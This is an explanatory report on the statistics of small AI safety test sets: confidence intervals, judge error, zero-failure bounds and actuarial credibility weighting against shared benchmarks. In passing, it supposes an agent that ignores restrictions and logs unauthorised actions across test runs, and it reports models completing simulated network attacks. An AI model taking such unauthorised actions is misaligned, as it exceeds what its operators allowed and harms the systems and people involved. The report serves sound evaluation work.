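# Small-sample AI safety evaluations and how much weight to give shared benchmarks

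## What in-house safety tests and shared benchmarks each measure

AI developers test for unsafe behaviour by giving a system prompts or tasks and counting how often it does something it should not, such as leaking a customer's records or explaining how to commit a crime. An in-house evaluation is a set of safety tests that a developer runs on its own system, in or near the setting where people will use it. A shared benchmark is a fixed set of safety tests run on many developers' systems and scored in the same way. In-house evaluations tend to be smaller than shared benchmarks but closer to how the system will be used. Insurers and medical statisticians have long combined a little direct evidence with a lot of indirect evidence, and AI developers could borrow their methods if certain assumptions hold.

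Suppose a developer's system fails 3 of 60 in-house tests, a rate of 5%, while comparable systems from other developers fail an average of 12% of the tests on a shared benchmark. When the developer states a failure rate for its own system, it could report 5% and ignore the other systems, report 12% on the grounds that 60 tests are too few to count, or choose a figure in between. If the threshold for release lies between 5% and 12%, the two extreme answers lead to opposite decisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), advises developers to set the threshold before testing so that nobody changes it to suit the results. A developer that chooses its estimation method after seeing the results can change the release decision just as easily.

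The failure rate is the probability that a system behaves unsafely on a test drawn from a stated population of tests. A claim about the failure rate has to name that population, because failing on 5% of questions from ordinary customers is quite different from failing on 5% of attacks written by security experts. The setting is the set of conditions under which someone tests or uses the system, including the language, the tools it can call, its users, its safeguards and the software version. A system's failure rates across types of harm and settings make up its risk profile, which a single average can hide. If all 3 failures in the example fell among 10 tests for data leakage, the system would have failed 30% of those and none of the other 50. The judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each output counts as a failure.

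### Why in-house sets are small

Writing and labelling good tests accounts for most of the expense. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that specialised test sets often hold only tens to hundreds of examples per task, because experts have to label them. One of their examples is CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or roughly $3,900 a contract.

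Developers seldom have suitable test material already. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the AI Verify Foundation, describes a pilot that matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. Most teams used test sets written for the specific application, and most had little historical data to build them from. IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so a set of 60 is not unusual.

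Running the tests also costs money, and the amount depends heavily on the system. Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, cost the most. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the two most expensive models cost about $14 per attempt, and the slowest took 82 minutes on average. At those rates, 60 tests would cost about $840 on either of the expensive models and take 82 hours of agent time on the slowest. Long simulations cost even more. *FutureSim* (2026) put one run at about $50 for one model and $150 for another, so 60 runs of the second would cost about $9,000. These are all capability benchmarks, but the cost of running an agent does not depend on whether the task tests capability or safety. Most companies can afford a single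 pass over 60 tests. Repeated passes are harder to afford, and *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a development cycle may involve dozens.

Tuning also reduces the number of tests available for the reported result. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of the data and reporting results on another part that the evaluators have not looked at. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20% to 30% of the items for the reported result, so a developer that wanted 60 untouched tests would need to write 200 to 300 in total.

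### What a shared benchmark adds and what it lacks

Shared benchmarks can be much larger than in-house tests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 types of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's written standard. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. A benchmark like this has more prompts than any single developer could afford, and it shows how other systems do under the same scoring. A developer with only 60 tests of its own has no other way of knowing whether a violation rate of 5% is typical.

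Despite its size, version 1.0 of AILuminate tests only single exchanges in American English. Its simulated users are naive or moderately informed, and Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. Some harms are very hard to measure with a common test. IMDA lists no public benchmark for data leakage, because what counts as a leak depends on which records the application can access. This may be why the companies in the AI Verify Foundation pilot rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications.

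Evaluators want to test every system with the same protocol so that the results are comparable, but they also want the protocol to resemble actual use. The more a developer adapts the prompts, tools and safeguards to its own product, the less comparable its results are with other developers'.

The choice of judge also affects the comparison. Chance in the selection of prompts matters less with 12,000 prompts than with 60, and Ghosh and colleagues report that the largest source of error they observed was the judge, a group of language models voting together. They designed it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, and as a result it wrongly flags many safe ones. In the example, suppose the benchmark's judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 5% of the safe ones. A system with a true failure rate of 7.4% would then score 12%. If human experts judged the 60 in-house tests more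 accurately, a good part of the gap between 5% and 12% would come from the difference between judges. Judges can differ even when the prompts are the same. Moonshot, the open-source toolkit that IMDA recommends, uses the AILuminate prompts but judges the responses with a different model instead of the confidential group that MLCommons uses.

### The questions in the set and the questions behind it

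A score of 3 failures in 60 can be used to judge two things, which people often confuse. One is how well the system does on these 60 tests, and the other is how well it would do on all similar tests that could have been in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The same distinction applies to failure rates in safety tests.

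If the developer's system always gave the same response to a given test, its failure rate on the fixed set of 60 would be exactly 5%, leaving aside the judge's mistakes, and the developer would learn nothing by running the set again. But the developer still wouldn't know how the system would do on a 61st test. That uncertainty comes from the choice of tests, and only new tests can reduce it. In practice, responses vary from run to run, so repeating each test somewhat improves the estimates of both the failure rate on these 60 tests and the rate on new ones.

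Keller and colleagues used results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes that work, explains that margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy than for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. The wider margins account for the benchmark's questions being a sample from a larger population. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a fixed benchmark even when the same data don't show which is better on questions of that type in general.

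A release decision nearly always needs the generalized figure, because customers will not type in the developer's 60 prompts. The exception is content that must never appear. For illegal material, IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark. The result on the fixed list matters here because the developer has to show that it has dealt with every known case. IMDA adds that a system that passes may still produce such content in cases outside the list.

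*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions for inferring a model's error on unseen data from its error on a test set. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out data it was trained on, and there must be enough of them. A developer that spent a month fixing whatever its 60 tests turned up has broken the independence condition, just as if it had trained the model on them, so its 5% error rate will be too low. The population of questions "similar to the questions in the benchmark" also depends on what the benchmark's designers had in mind, which may be very different from what a hospital's patients ask. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out more broadly that many safety metrics are proxies for the risk people care about, and so measure it imperfectly. Generalized accuracy accounts for the luck of the draw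 among similar questions, but not for a mismatch between the questions and the use.

### Three kinds of outside result

"Outside data" can mean results from other systems on the same tests, from the same system on other tests, or from earlier versions of the same system. Any of these can make an estimate based on 60 tests more precise, but each requires a different assumption.

Results from other systems on the same tests help if nothing known beforehand distinguishes the developer's system from the others. Statisticians call this judgement exchangeability. It fails if the developer already knows of a difference, such as a filter that none of the other systems has. Results from other systems are hard to get for in-house tests because few developers will run a competitor's private test set. A NIST programme announced in July 2026 could change this a little. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches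 AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers and domain experts can contribute their own datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them and return comparative results.

Using a system's results from other tests requires assuming that a system that does well on one set of tests tends to do well on the other, but not that different systems are alike. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine agent benchmarks, with separate terms for lasting differences between models and for the part of a model's performance that depends on the benchmark. The benchmark-dependent part can change which model ranks higher even when the models' averages stay the same. If that part is large for safety tests too, a good score on other tests is weak evidence about one's own setting.

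A developer that uses results from earlier versions of the same system on the same 60 items, which look like the safest source, has to assume that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. Often, that is what the developer is testing for. IMDA warns that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can erode a model's safeguards, and tells developers to repeat the relevant tests after changes. A system can also change without a new version number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power.

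The 12% in the running example comes from other systems and other tests, so using it to adjust the 5% requires both the assumption about systems and the one about tests. It would help the developer considerably to run its own system on the shared benchmark. If the system scored 12% there too, it would look like a typical system that had been tested on an easier in-house set. A score of 4% would suggest that it is safer than most.

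### Mean, variance, prior and posterior

The methods for combining the two sources use four ideas from statistics. The first is the mean, or average. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the mean of the 60 results is 3/60, which is the observed failure rate.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out values are. Another 60 tests of the same system might have produced 1 failure or 6, and the variance of the observed failure rate describes how much that rate would change from one set of tests to the next. True failure rates also differ between systems, and the variance of those rates is the between-system variance. Three systems with failure rates of 11%, 12% and 13% have the same mean as three with rates of 2%, 12% and 22%, but a much smaller variance.

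A prior describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before a developer looks at its own results. The posterior is the prior updated with those results. For small test sets, one simple option that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With 3 failures in 60 tests, the posterior mean is then 4/62, or about 6.5%. Using this prior affects the mean as much as adding two imaginary tests, one passed and one failed, so the mean depends mostly on the developer's own data.

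A developer could instead use the shared benchmark to build a prior with its mean at 12%. In the standard calculation for pass/fail data, the posterior mean would then fall between 5% and 12%. Credibility theory, the insurers' version of this calculation, expresses the balance as a weight on the developer's own results. The more tightly the prior clusters around 12%, the closer the posterior mean moves to that figure, and the variance between systems should determine how tight the prior is. If nearly every comparable system fails between 11% and 13% of the time, a true rate of 5% would be surprising, and 60 tests would be weak evidence for it. If the others range from 2% to 30%, the developer can learn very little about its own system from their average.

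## What a few dozen tests can and cannot establish

If the developer's system had a true failure rate of 12%, like the average system on the shared benchmark, it would still fail 3 or fewer of 60 tests about 6% of the time. A result of 5% is therefore limited evidence of the true rate on its own, and the developer needs a range of plausible rates alongside it. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a procedure meant to capture the true rate in 95% of samples. The share of samples in which the procedure actually does so, called its coverage, can be well below 95% when there are few tests.

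### Four intervals for one result

The best-known interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model evaluations with many questions. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically is from the true one. For pass/fail tests it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tests. Here that is √(0.05 × 0.95/60), or about 2.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 5% gives an interval from −0.5% to 10.5%.

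A failure rate of −0.5% is impossible. The bell curve is symmetrical, but when failures are rare, the possible results cluster near zero and trail off above it. If the system had passed all 60 tests, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have run from 0% to 0%, as if 60 tests could prove that the system never fails.

The Wilson interval (1927) avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It includes every candidate whose distance from the observed 5% is at most 1.96 times that candidate's standard error. For a candidate rate of 12%, that limit is 8.2 percentage points, and the observed rate is only 7 points away, so the interval includes 12%. It excludes 1%, which is 4 points from the observed rate, because the limit there is 2.5 points. The full interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%.

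The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its coverage is always at least 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

The Bayesian version starts from a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, written as Beta(1, 1). Each failure adds 1 to the first number and each pass adds 1 to the second, so 3 failures and 57 passes give a posterior of Beta(4, 58). The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 1.8% to 13.7%. Given that prior, there is about a 13% chance that the true failure rate is above 10%, and a 5.5% chance that it is above 12%. A developer with a release threshold of 10% can use the 13% figure directly.

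| Method | Interval for 3 failures in 60 | Coverage if the true rate is 5% and n is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.5% to 10.5% | 81% |
| Wilson | 1.7% to 13.7% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.0% to 13.9% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 1.8% to 13.7% | 97% |

The last column is calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. A system that truly fails 5% of the time will fail 0 or 1 of 60 tests in about 19% of samples, and in all of those samples the normal interval lies entirely below 5%. Nearly all of the normal interval's misses therefore make the system look safer than it is. A developer using the normal interval would also announce that its system beats the benchmark average of 12%, which 60 tests can't show under the other three methods because their intervals include 12%.

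More tests narrow the range slowly, and halving its width takes roughly four times as many. A result of 5 failures in 100 tests would give a Wilson interval of 2.2% to 11.2%, which just excludes 12%. With 12 failures in 240, the interval would run from 2.9% to 8.5%.

### Simulated evaluations

The 81% in the table applies to one true rate and one sample size. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage over a wider range, using simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset, they built intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation five times to check that the results were stable.

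At every dataset size, the normal interval contained the true rate less often than intended. Even with 100 questions, its nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much their average varies, also fell short of its target. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior came close to their targets even on the smallest datasets.

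The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and most of those are far from the low rates that matter in safety testing. With 100 tests and a true failure rate of 5%, the normal interval's coverage is about 88%, calculated from the binomial distribution. A developer of a fairly safe system should therefore expect coverage below the average.

The design also gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same flat distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower distributions instead, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small datasets. That is a safer error than being too narrow, and it shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

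Bowyer and colleagues criticize Miller, among others, for using the normal interval, but they object to it only for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred results. Like Miller, they want error bars on every result and accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, because under his assumptions it takes 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. But he also applies the normal formula to a coding test of 164 problems, and the criticism is fair there. The Wilson interval takes no extra effort and performs no worse on large sets, so a developer with 60 tests has no good reason to use the normal one.

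### When 60 tests are fewer than 60

All four intervals assume that the tests are independent, meaning that failing one doesn't make failing another more likely. Test writers often break this assumption to save effort, for example by writing 20 scenarios and wording each in three slightly different ways. If the system treats all three versions alike, the developer has 20 pieces of evidence instead of 60. One failed scenario in 20 is still a rate of 5%, but the Wilson interval now runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

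Miller computed standard errors on real benchmarks with and without a correction for clustering, the tendency of related questions to share an outcome. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, those 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised it by only 10%.

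With few tests, the correction has the same problem as the normal interval. If the 3 failures in the example are the three versions of a single scenario, Miller's formula widens the interval to between −4.6% and 14.6%. That width better reflects the uncertainty, but the lower end is even less plausible. The size of the correction is also uncertain, since 3 failures provide almost no evidence of how strongly results cluster.

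Bowyer and colleagues also simulated this case, giving each group of questions its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. Neither the plain normal interval nor Miller's corrected version reached its target coverage on small datasets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian hierarchical model, which modelled the groups explicitly, did so at every size. Hierarchical models can also pool results across systems. Without one, a developer can cautiously count scenarios instead of prompts. Asking for several outputs to the same prompt doesn't add independent tests either.

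Agents make the independence problem harder to avoid, because a single run contains many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over 10 attempts, or about 220 of 320. Only the 10 attempts can be treated as independent trials, because an attacker that gets stuck halfway never reaches the later steps. The 3 attempts that completed all 32 steps account for 96 of the 220. Treating all 320 steps as independent would give a Wilson interval of 63% to 74% for the completion rate, which is too narrow.

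The same goes for unsafe actions. An agent that ignores one restriction may well ignore several more before the run ends. Suppose a developer logs 20 unauthorised actions over 120 runs, all of them in the same 10 runs. Dividing 20 by 120 gives an average of about 0.17 unauthorised actions per run, not the probability that a run contains one. The share of runs with at least one unauthorised action is 10 in 120, or 8.3%, with a Wilson interval of 4.6% to 14.7%. The number of unauthorised actions in a bad run may greatly affect the harm done, but the developer should report it separately.

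### Comparing two small sets

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better or worse than the last, and answering that takes more data than estimating a single rate. On AISI's range, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals overlap heavily, at 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second.

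A direct test is better than comparing intervals, because two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test shows that if the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would divide the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. That is far above the usual 5% threshold, so chance could easily explain the doubling.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is strict with samples this small. They recommend estimating a separate posterior for each system's success rate and calculating the probability that one rate exceeds the other. With flat priors, the newer checkpoint has about a 90% chance of having the higher success rate on this range. Both calculations are correct, and they suit different purposes. Someone planning cyber defences could reasonably act on a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint is more dangerous, but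 a published claim of progress should have more runs behind it. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% four times out of five would take around 40 runs of each checkpoint, and the result would still describe only one simulated network.

When two systems take the same tests, the developer can compare them test by test, which removes much of the noise from differences in test difficulty. In Miller's worked example, where the correlation between two models' scores is 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Researchers disagree about the best interval for paired results in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that the older Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false alarms and ran much faster than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

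Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods automatically, with defaults based on its own simulations. For a single pass/fail rate with 15 to 100 tests, it uses the Wilson interval, in line with Bowyer and colleagues, and Arawjo strongly warns against the bootstrap. In one demonstration, he scored eight prompts for a small model on 120 support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to imitate a small test set. The highest-scoring prompt in these samples was suboptimal 43% of the time. Evalstats reports no statistics below 15 tests, which Arawjo presents as a practical cutoff.

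### Errors from a model judge

The intervals so far also depend on the judge being right about every output. Running more tests doesn't average out a judge's mistakes, so even a very narrow interval can be centred on the wrong value. Comparisons between two systems are especially unreliable if the judge's mistakes favour one of them.

Arawjo illustrates this with 60 synthetic transcripts, scored out of 25. A new version of a writing tool is truly 1.5 points better than the old one, but it writes shorter answers and the simulated judge gives higher scores to long ones. On the judge's raw scores, the new version is 0.08 points worse, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98, even though the judge's agreement with human labels is 0.83 out of 1. Arawjo then applies prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample of the outputs to estimate the judge's bias and adjust the result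 for all the outputs. After the correction, the new version is 1.43 points better, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

He built that example to make the point, but his simulations show the danger is fairly general. For pass/fail scores, better agreement between judge and humans reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In one simulated case, the judge scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. Tests on its raw scores still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

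The correction saves little work when the set is small. By Arawjo's formula, the number of human labels a corrected result is worth depends on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the squared correlation is 0.4, the lowest value he advises aiming for, labelling 30 of the 60 tests by hand gives roughly the precision of 38 human labels. Labelling all 60 removes the need for the correction. The model judge becomes useful when there are many more outputs than people can read. With 1,000 outputs and the same correlation, 60 human labels would be worth about 96. The correction requires that people choose the outputs to label at random and don't also use them to tune the judge.

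### Zero failures and very rare ones

A result with no failures is the easiest to over-interpret. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 60, this bound is 4.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n for all but very small n, an approximation often called the rule of three.

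A perfect score on 60 tests supports only the claim that the system fails less than about 5% of the time, at 95% confidence. A system that fails once in 100 uses would pass all 60 tests 55% of the time. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million requires nearly 3 million. The most expensive coding agents in *Video2World* cost $14 an attempt to run. At that price, the two sets of tests would cost about $42,000 and $42 million. A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 4,700 tests.

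The same caution applies when a test finds no dangerous capability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that no model had solved AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If an earlier model had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%.

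Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as that critical equipment in passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for time t₀ without failing.

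In their model, failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer's prior belief about that rate has two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. If the observer has no prior knowledge, this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years, before giving the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

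The equivalent for separate tests, assuming a flat prior, is that after n clean results, the next m will all be clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 60 clean tests, a developer has about an even chance of getting through 60 more customer conversations without a failure, and a 1% chance of getting through 6,000. These odds may be too pessimistic for a well-built system, but the developer can only justify better ones with evidence from outside the 60 tests.

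Fixing the faults that tests reveal helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing raised the estimated average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the fix are weaker evidence afterwards. Retraining a model to remove one kind of failure carries the same risk.

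Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that what testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. They reject later citations of the 1993 paper as having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging whether an output is correct then mattered more than the number of tests.

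In an AI evaluation, the judge decides whether each response is unsafe. If it misses 1 in 5 unsafe responses, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe responses after 60 clean tests rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. If it wrongly flags 1 safe response in 1,000, a run of 3 million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people must check each one before the developer can claim a clean result.

Since testing alone can't support very strong claims, Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including experience with similar products. They found that this experience has two weaknesses. The new product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters, and even if it doesn't, a short record proves little. If 10 earlier products from the same process all met their target, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting its target. A long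 test without failures raises confidence further, but not dramatically.

They were writing about claims of one failure in a billion hours. A developer trying to tell a 5% failure rate from a 12% one needs far less outside evidence, and results from similar enough systems can realistically provide it.

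## How credibility theory weighs own results against a group average

Insurers have worked on a version of the developer's problem for more than a century. A machine shop that buys insurance against injuries to its workers has an accident record of its own, and the insurer also knows the average record of all machine shops. A small shop's record may be mostly luck, while a large shop's record may be a better guide than the average. In 1918, Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, described the insurer's task as striking a balance between the two, and actuaries have since built a branch of mathematics around it, credibility theory. Its basic formula is a weighted average:

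estimate = Z × own result + (1 − Z) × group average

Credibility theory is about how to choose Z, the weight from 0 to 1 that an estimate gives to a system's own results rather than the group average. If a system fails 3 of 60 in-house tests and the group average is 12%, a Z of 1 gives an estimated failure rate of 5% and a Z of 0 gives 12%.

Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium*, asked how much data an insurer needs to set a premium from the claims alone, and the oldest rule for Z answers that question. Whitney also took into account how much businesses in the same class truly differ. Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived a general formula from that idea. He and Erwin Straub extended it in 1970 to cases with unequal amounts of data. The technique is now routine in insurance. According to *Credibility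 and Bonus-Malus*, American actuaries have a professional standard for it, and several insurance laws require its use.

### The limited-fluctuation rule

The older rule sets how much data an insurer needs before it can ignore the group average. Mahler and Dean (2001) explain the most common version in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries. The insurer wants a 90% chance that the observed number of claims will fall within 5% of the expected number. If claims arrive independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so an expected count of n has a standard deviation of √n. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so 0.05n must be at least 1.645√n. The minimum n is therefore (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. Data with that many claims get full credibility, a Z of 1.

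With fewer than 1,082 claims, the data get partial credibility, Z = √(n/1,082). An average based on n claims has 1,082/n times the variance that the standard allows. Multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by Z², so setting Z² to n/1,082 brings the variance back to the permitted level. The method is called "limited fluctuation" because it limits how much chance variation in the insurer's own data can move the estimate.

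In an AI evaluation, failures take the place of claims. With three failures, the developer's 60 tests get a weight of √(3/1,082), or about 0.05, so the estimate is 11.6%, almost the same as it would be without them. A system that fails 12% of the time would need about 9,000 tests to reach full credibility. Pass/fail counts vary slightly less than Poisson counts, which lowers the full-credibility standard to around 950 failures but barely changes the weight.

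The weight depends heavily on the two percentages in the standard. Mahler and Dean's table of alternatives runs from 18 claims, for an 80% chance of being within 30%, to 151,367 claims, for a 99.99% chance of being within 1%. With the 18-claim standard, the developer's results would get a weight of 0.41, and the estimate would be 9.1%. The 151,367-claim standard would leave the estimate at almost exactly 12%. Mahler and Dean acknowledge that the method involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments" but point out that actuaries have found it very useful for decades.

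If a developer bases the weight on observed failures, a system with no failures can also get a worse estimate than one with a few. A system that passes all 60 tests gets no weight for its own record, so its estimate is the group's 12%, while a system that fails 3 gets 11.6%. Mahler and Dean note that n should ideally be the expected number of claims, and actuaries use the observed number only because they often don't know the expected one. At the group's rate, 60 tests would produce 7.2 failures. That gives a weight of 0.08 whatever the result, so a clean record lowers the estimate, as it should.

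Neither adjustment helps with the other 95% of the weight, which goes to the comparison figure. The derivation treats this figure as a fixed number with no variance and doesn't account for its relevance to the case at hand. According to OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, the figure can be last year's average adjusted for inflation, the average of a much larger pool, or "some other relevant quantity selected by the actuary". If the developer chose a harder benchmark on which the average system fails 40% of the time, the weight on its own results would still be 0.05 and the estimate would be 38%. The weight would also be the same whether comparable systems all failed about 12% of the time or had failure rates ranging from 2% to 30%.

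Insurers can often accept giving their own results little weight because the other figure is a good one. In one of Mahler and Dean's examples, it is the current premium rate for carpenters, presumably based on an earlier review of carpenters' claims. There is much less reason to give 95% of the weight to an average over other companies' AI systems on different tests.

### Bühlmann's formula

Bühlmann chose the weight that makes the estimate as accurate as possible on average across the group. Call a system's true failure rate θ, its observed rate over n tests p, and the average true rate in the group m. The estimate has the form a + bp, and the task is to find the a and b that minimise the average squared distance between the estimate and θ. The error splits into two parts:

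(a + bp) − θ = b(p − θ) + [a − (1 − b)θ]

The first part comes from luck in the draw of tests, and the second from the system's difference from the rest of the group. For any given θ, the luck averages out to zero, so the average squared error is simply the sum of the average squares of the two parts. Setting a to (1 − b)m makes the second part as small as it can be for a given b. The remaining average squared error is

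b²s²/n + (1 − b)²τ²

Here s² is the within-system variance, meaning how much the result of a single test varies for a given system, averaged over the group. The between-system variance is τ². A larger b lets in more luck but ignores less of the real difference between systems. The sum is smallest when bs²/n equals (1 − b)τ², and solving for b gives the credibility weight:

Z = n/(n + K), where K = s²/τ²

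This derivation holds for any distribution of true failure rates, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that m and τ² describe the failure rates comparable systems would have on the developer's own kind of test.

For pass/fail tests, the within-system variance is the average of θ(1 − θ), which equals m(1 − m) − τ². Suppose the true failure rates of comparable systems have a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so most fall between 4% and 20%. Then s² is 0.1056 − 0.0016, or 0.104, and K is 0.104/0.0016, or 65. With 60 tests, Z is 60/125, or 0.48, and the estimate is 0.48 × 5% + 0.52 × 12%, or about 8.6%.

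If the standard deviation is 8 points instead, K falls to 15.5, Z rises to about 0.79 and the estimate is 6.4%. The developer's results and the group average are the same in both calculations, so the change in the spread of the other systems alone moves the estimate by more than 2 points. The limited-fluctuation weight of 0.05 would be right if the standard deviation were about 1 point, meaning the systems were nearly interchangeable.

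Combining the sources helps most when they are about equally accurate on their own. With a standard deviation of 4 points, an estimate from 60 tests has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 4.2 points, the group average has a typical error of 4.0, and the weighted estimate has a typical error of 2.9. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the developer's tests alone have a typical error of 4.1 points, and weighting reduces it only to 3.6.

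If a developer doesn't know the spread, underestimating it is riskier than overestimating it. If it assumes 4 points when the true spread is 8, its typical error is 4.6 points, which is larger than if it had ignored the group and used only its own 60 tests. If it assumes 8 points when the true spread is 4, its typical error is 3.4 points, which is still smaller than the error from using the 60 tests alone.

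Whitney had derived nearly the same formula half a century earlier. He assumed that true accident rates within a class follow a bell curve, and he got his weight by approximating the solution of a cubic equation. In modern notation, if the class average is known exactly, his K is m(1 − m)/τ². When the standard deviation τ is 4 points, his K is 66 and Bühlmann's is 65.

### K as a number of imaginary tests

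For pass/fail data with a beta prior, Bühlmann's estimate equals the Bayesian posterior mean. The flat prior counted as only two imaginary tests. A prior with the group's mean of 12% and standard deviation of 4 points is Beta(7.8, 57.2), which counts as 65, with 7.8 failures. Adding the developer's 3 failures and 57 passes gives a posterior of Beta(10.8, 114.2), whose mean is 10.8/125, or 8.6%.

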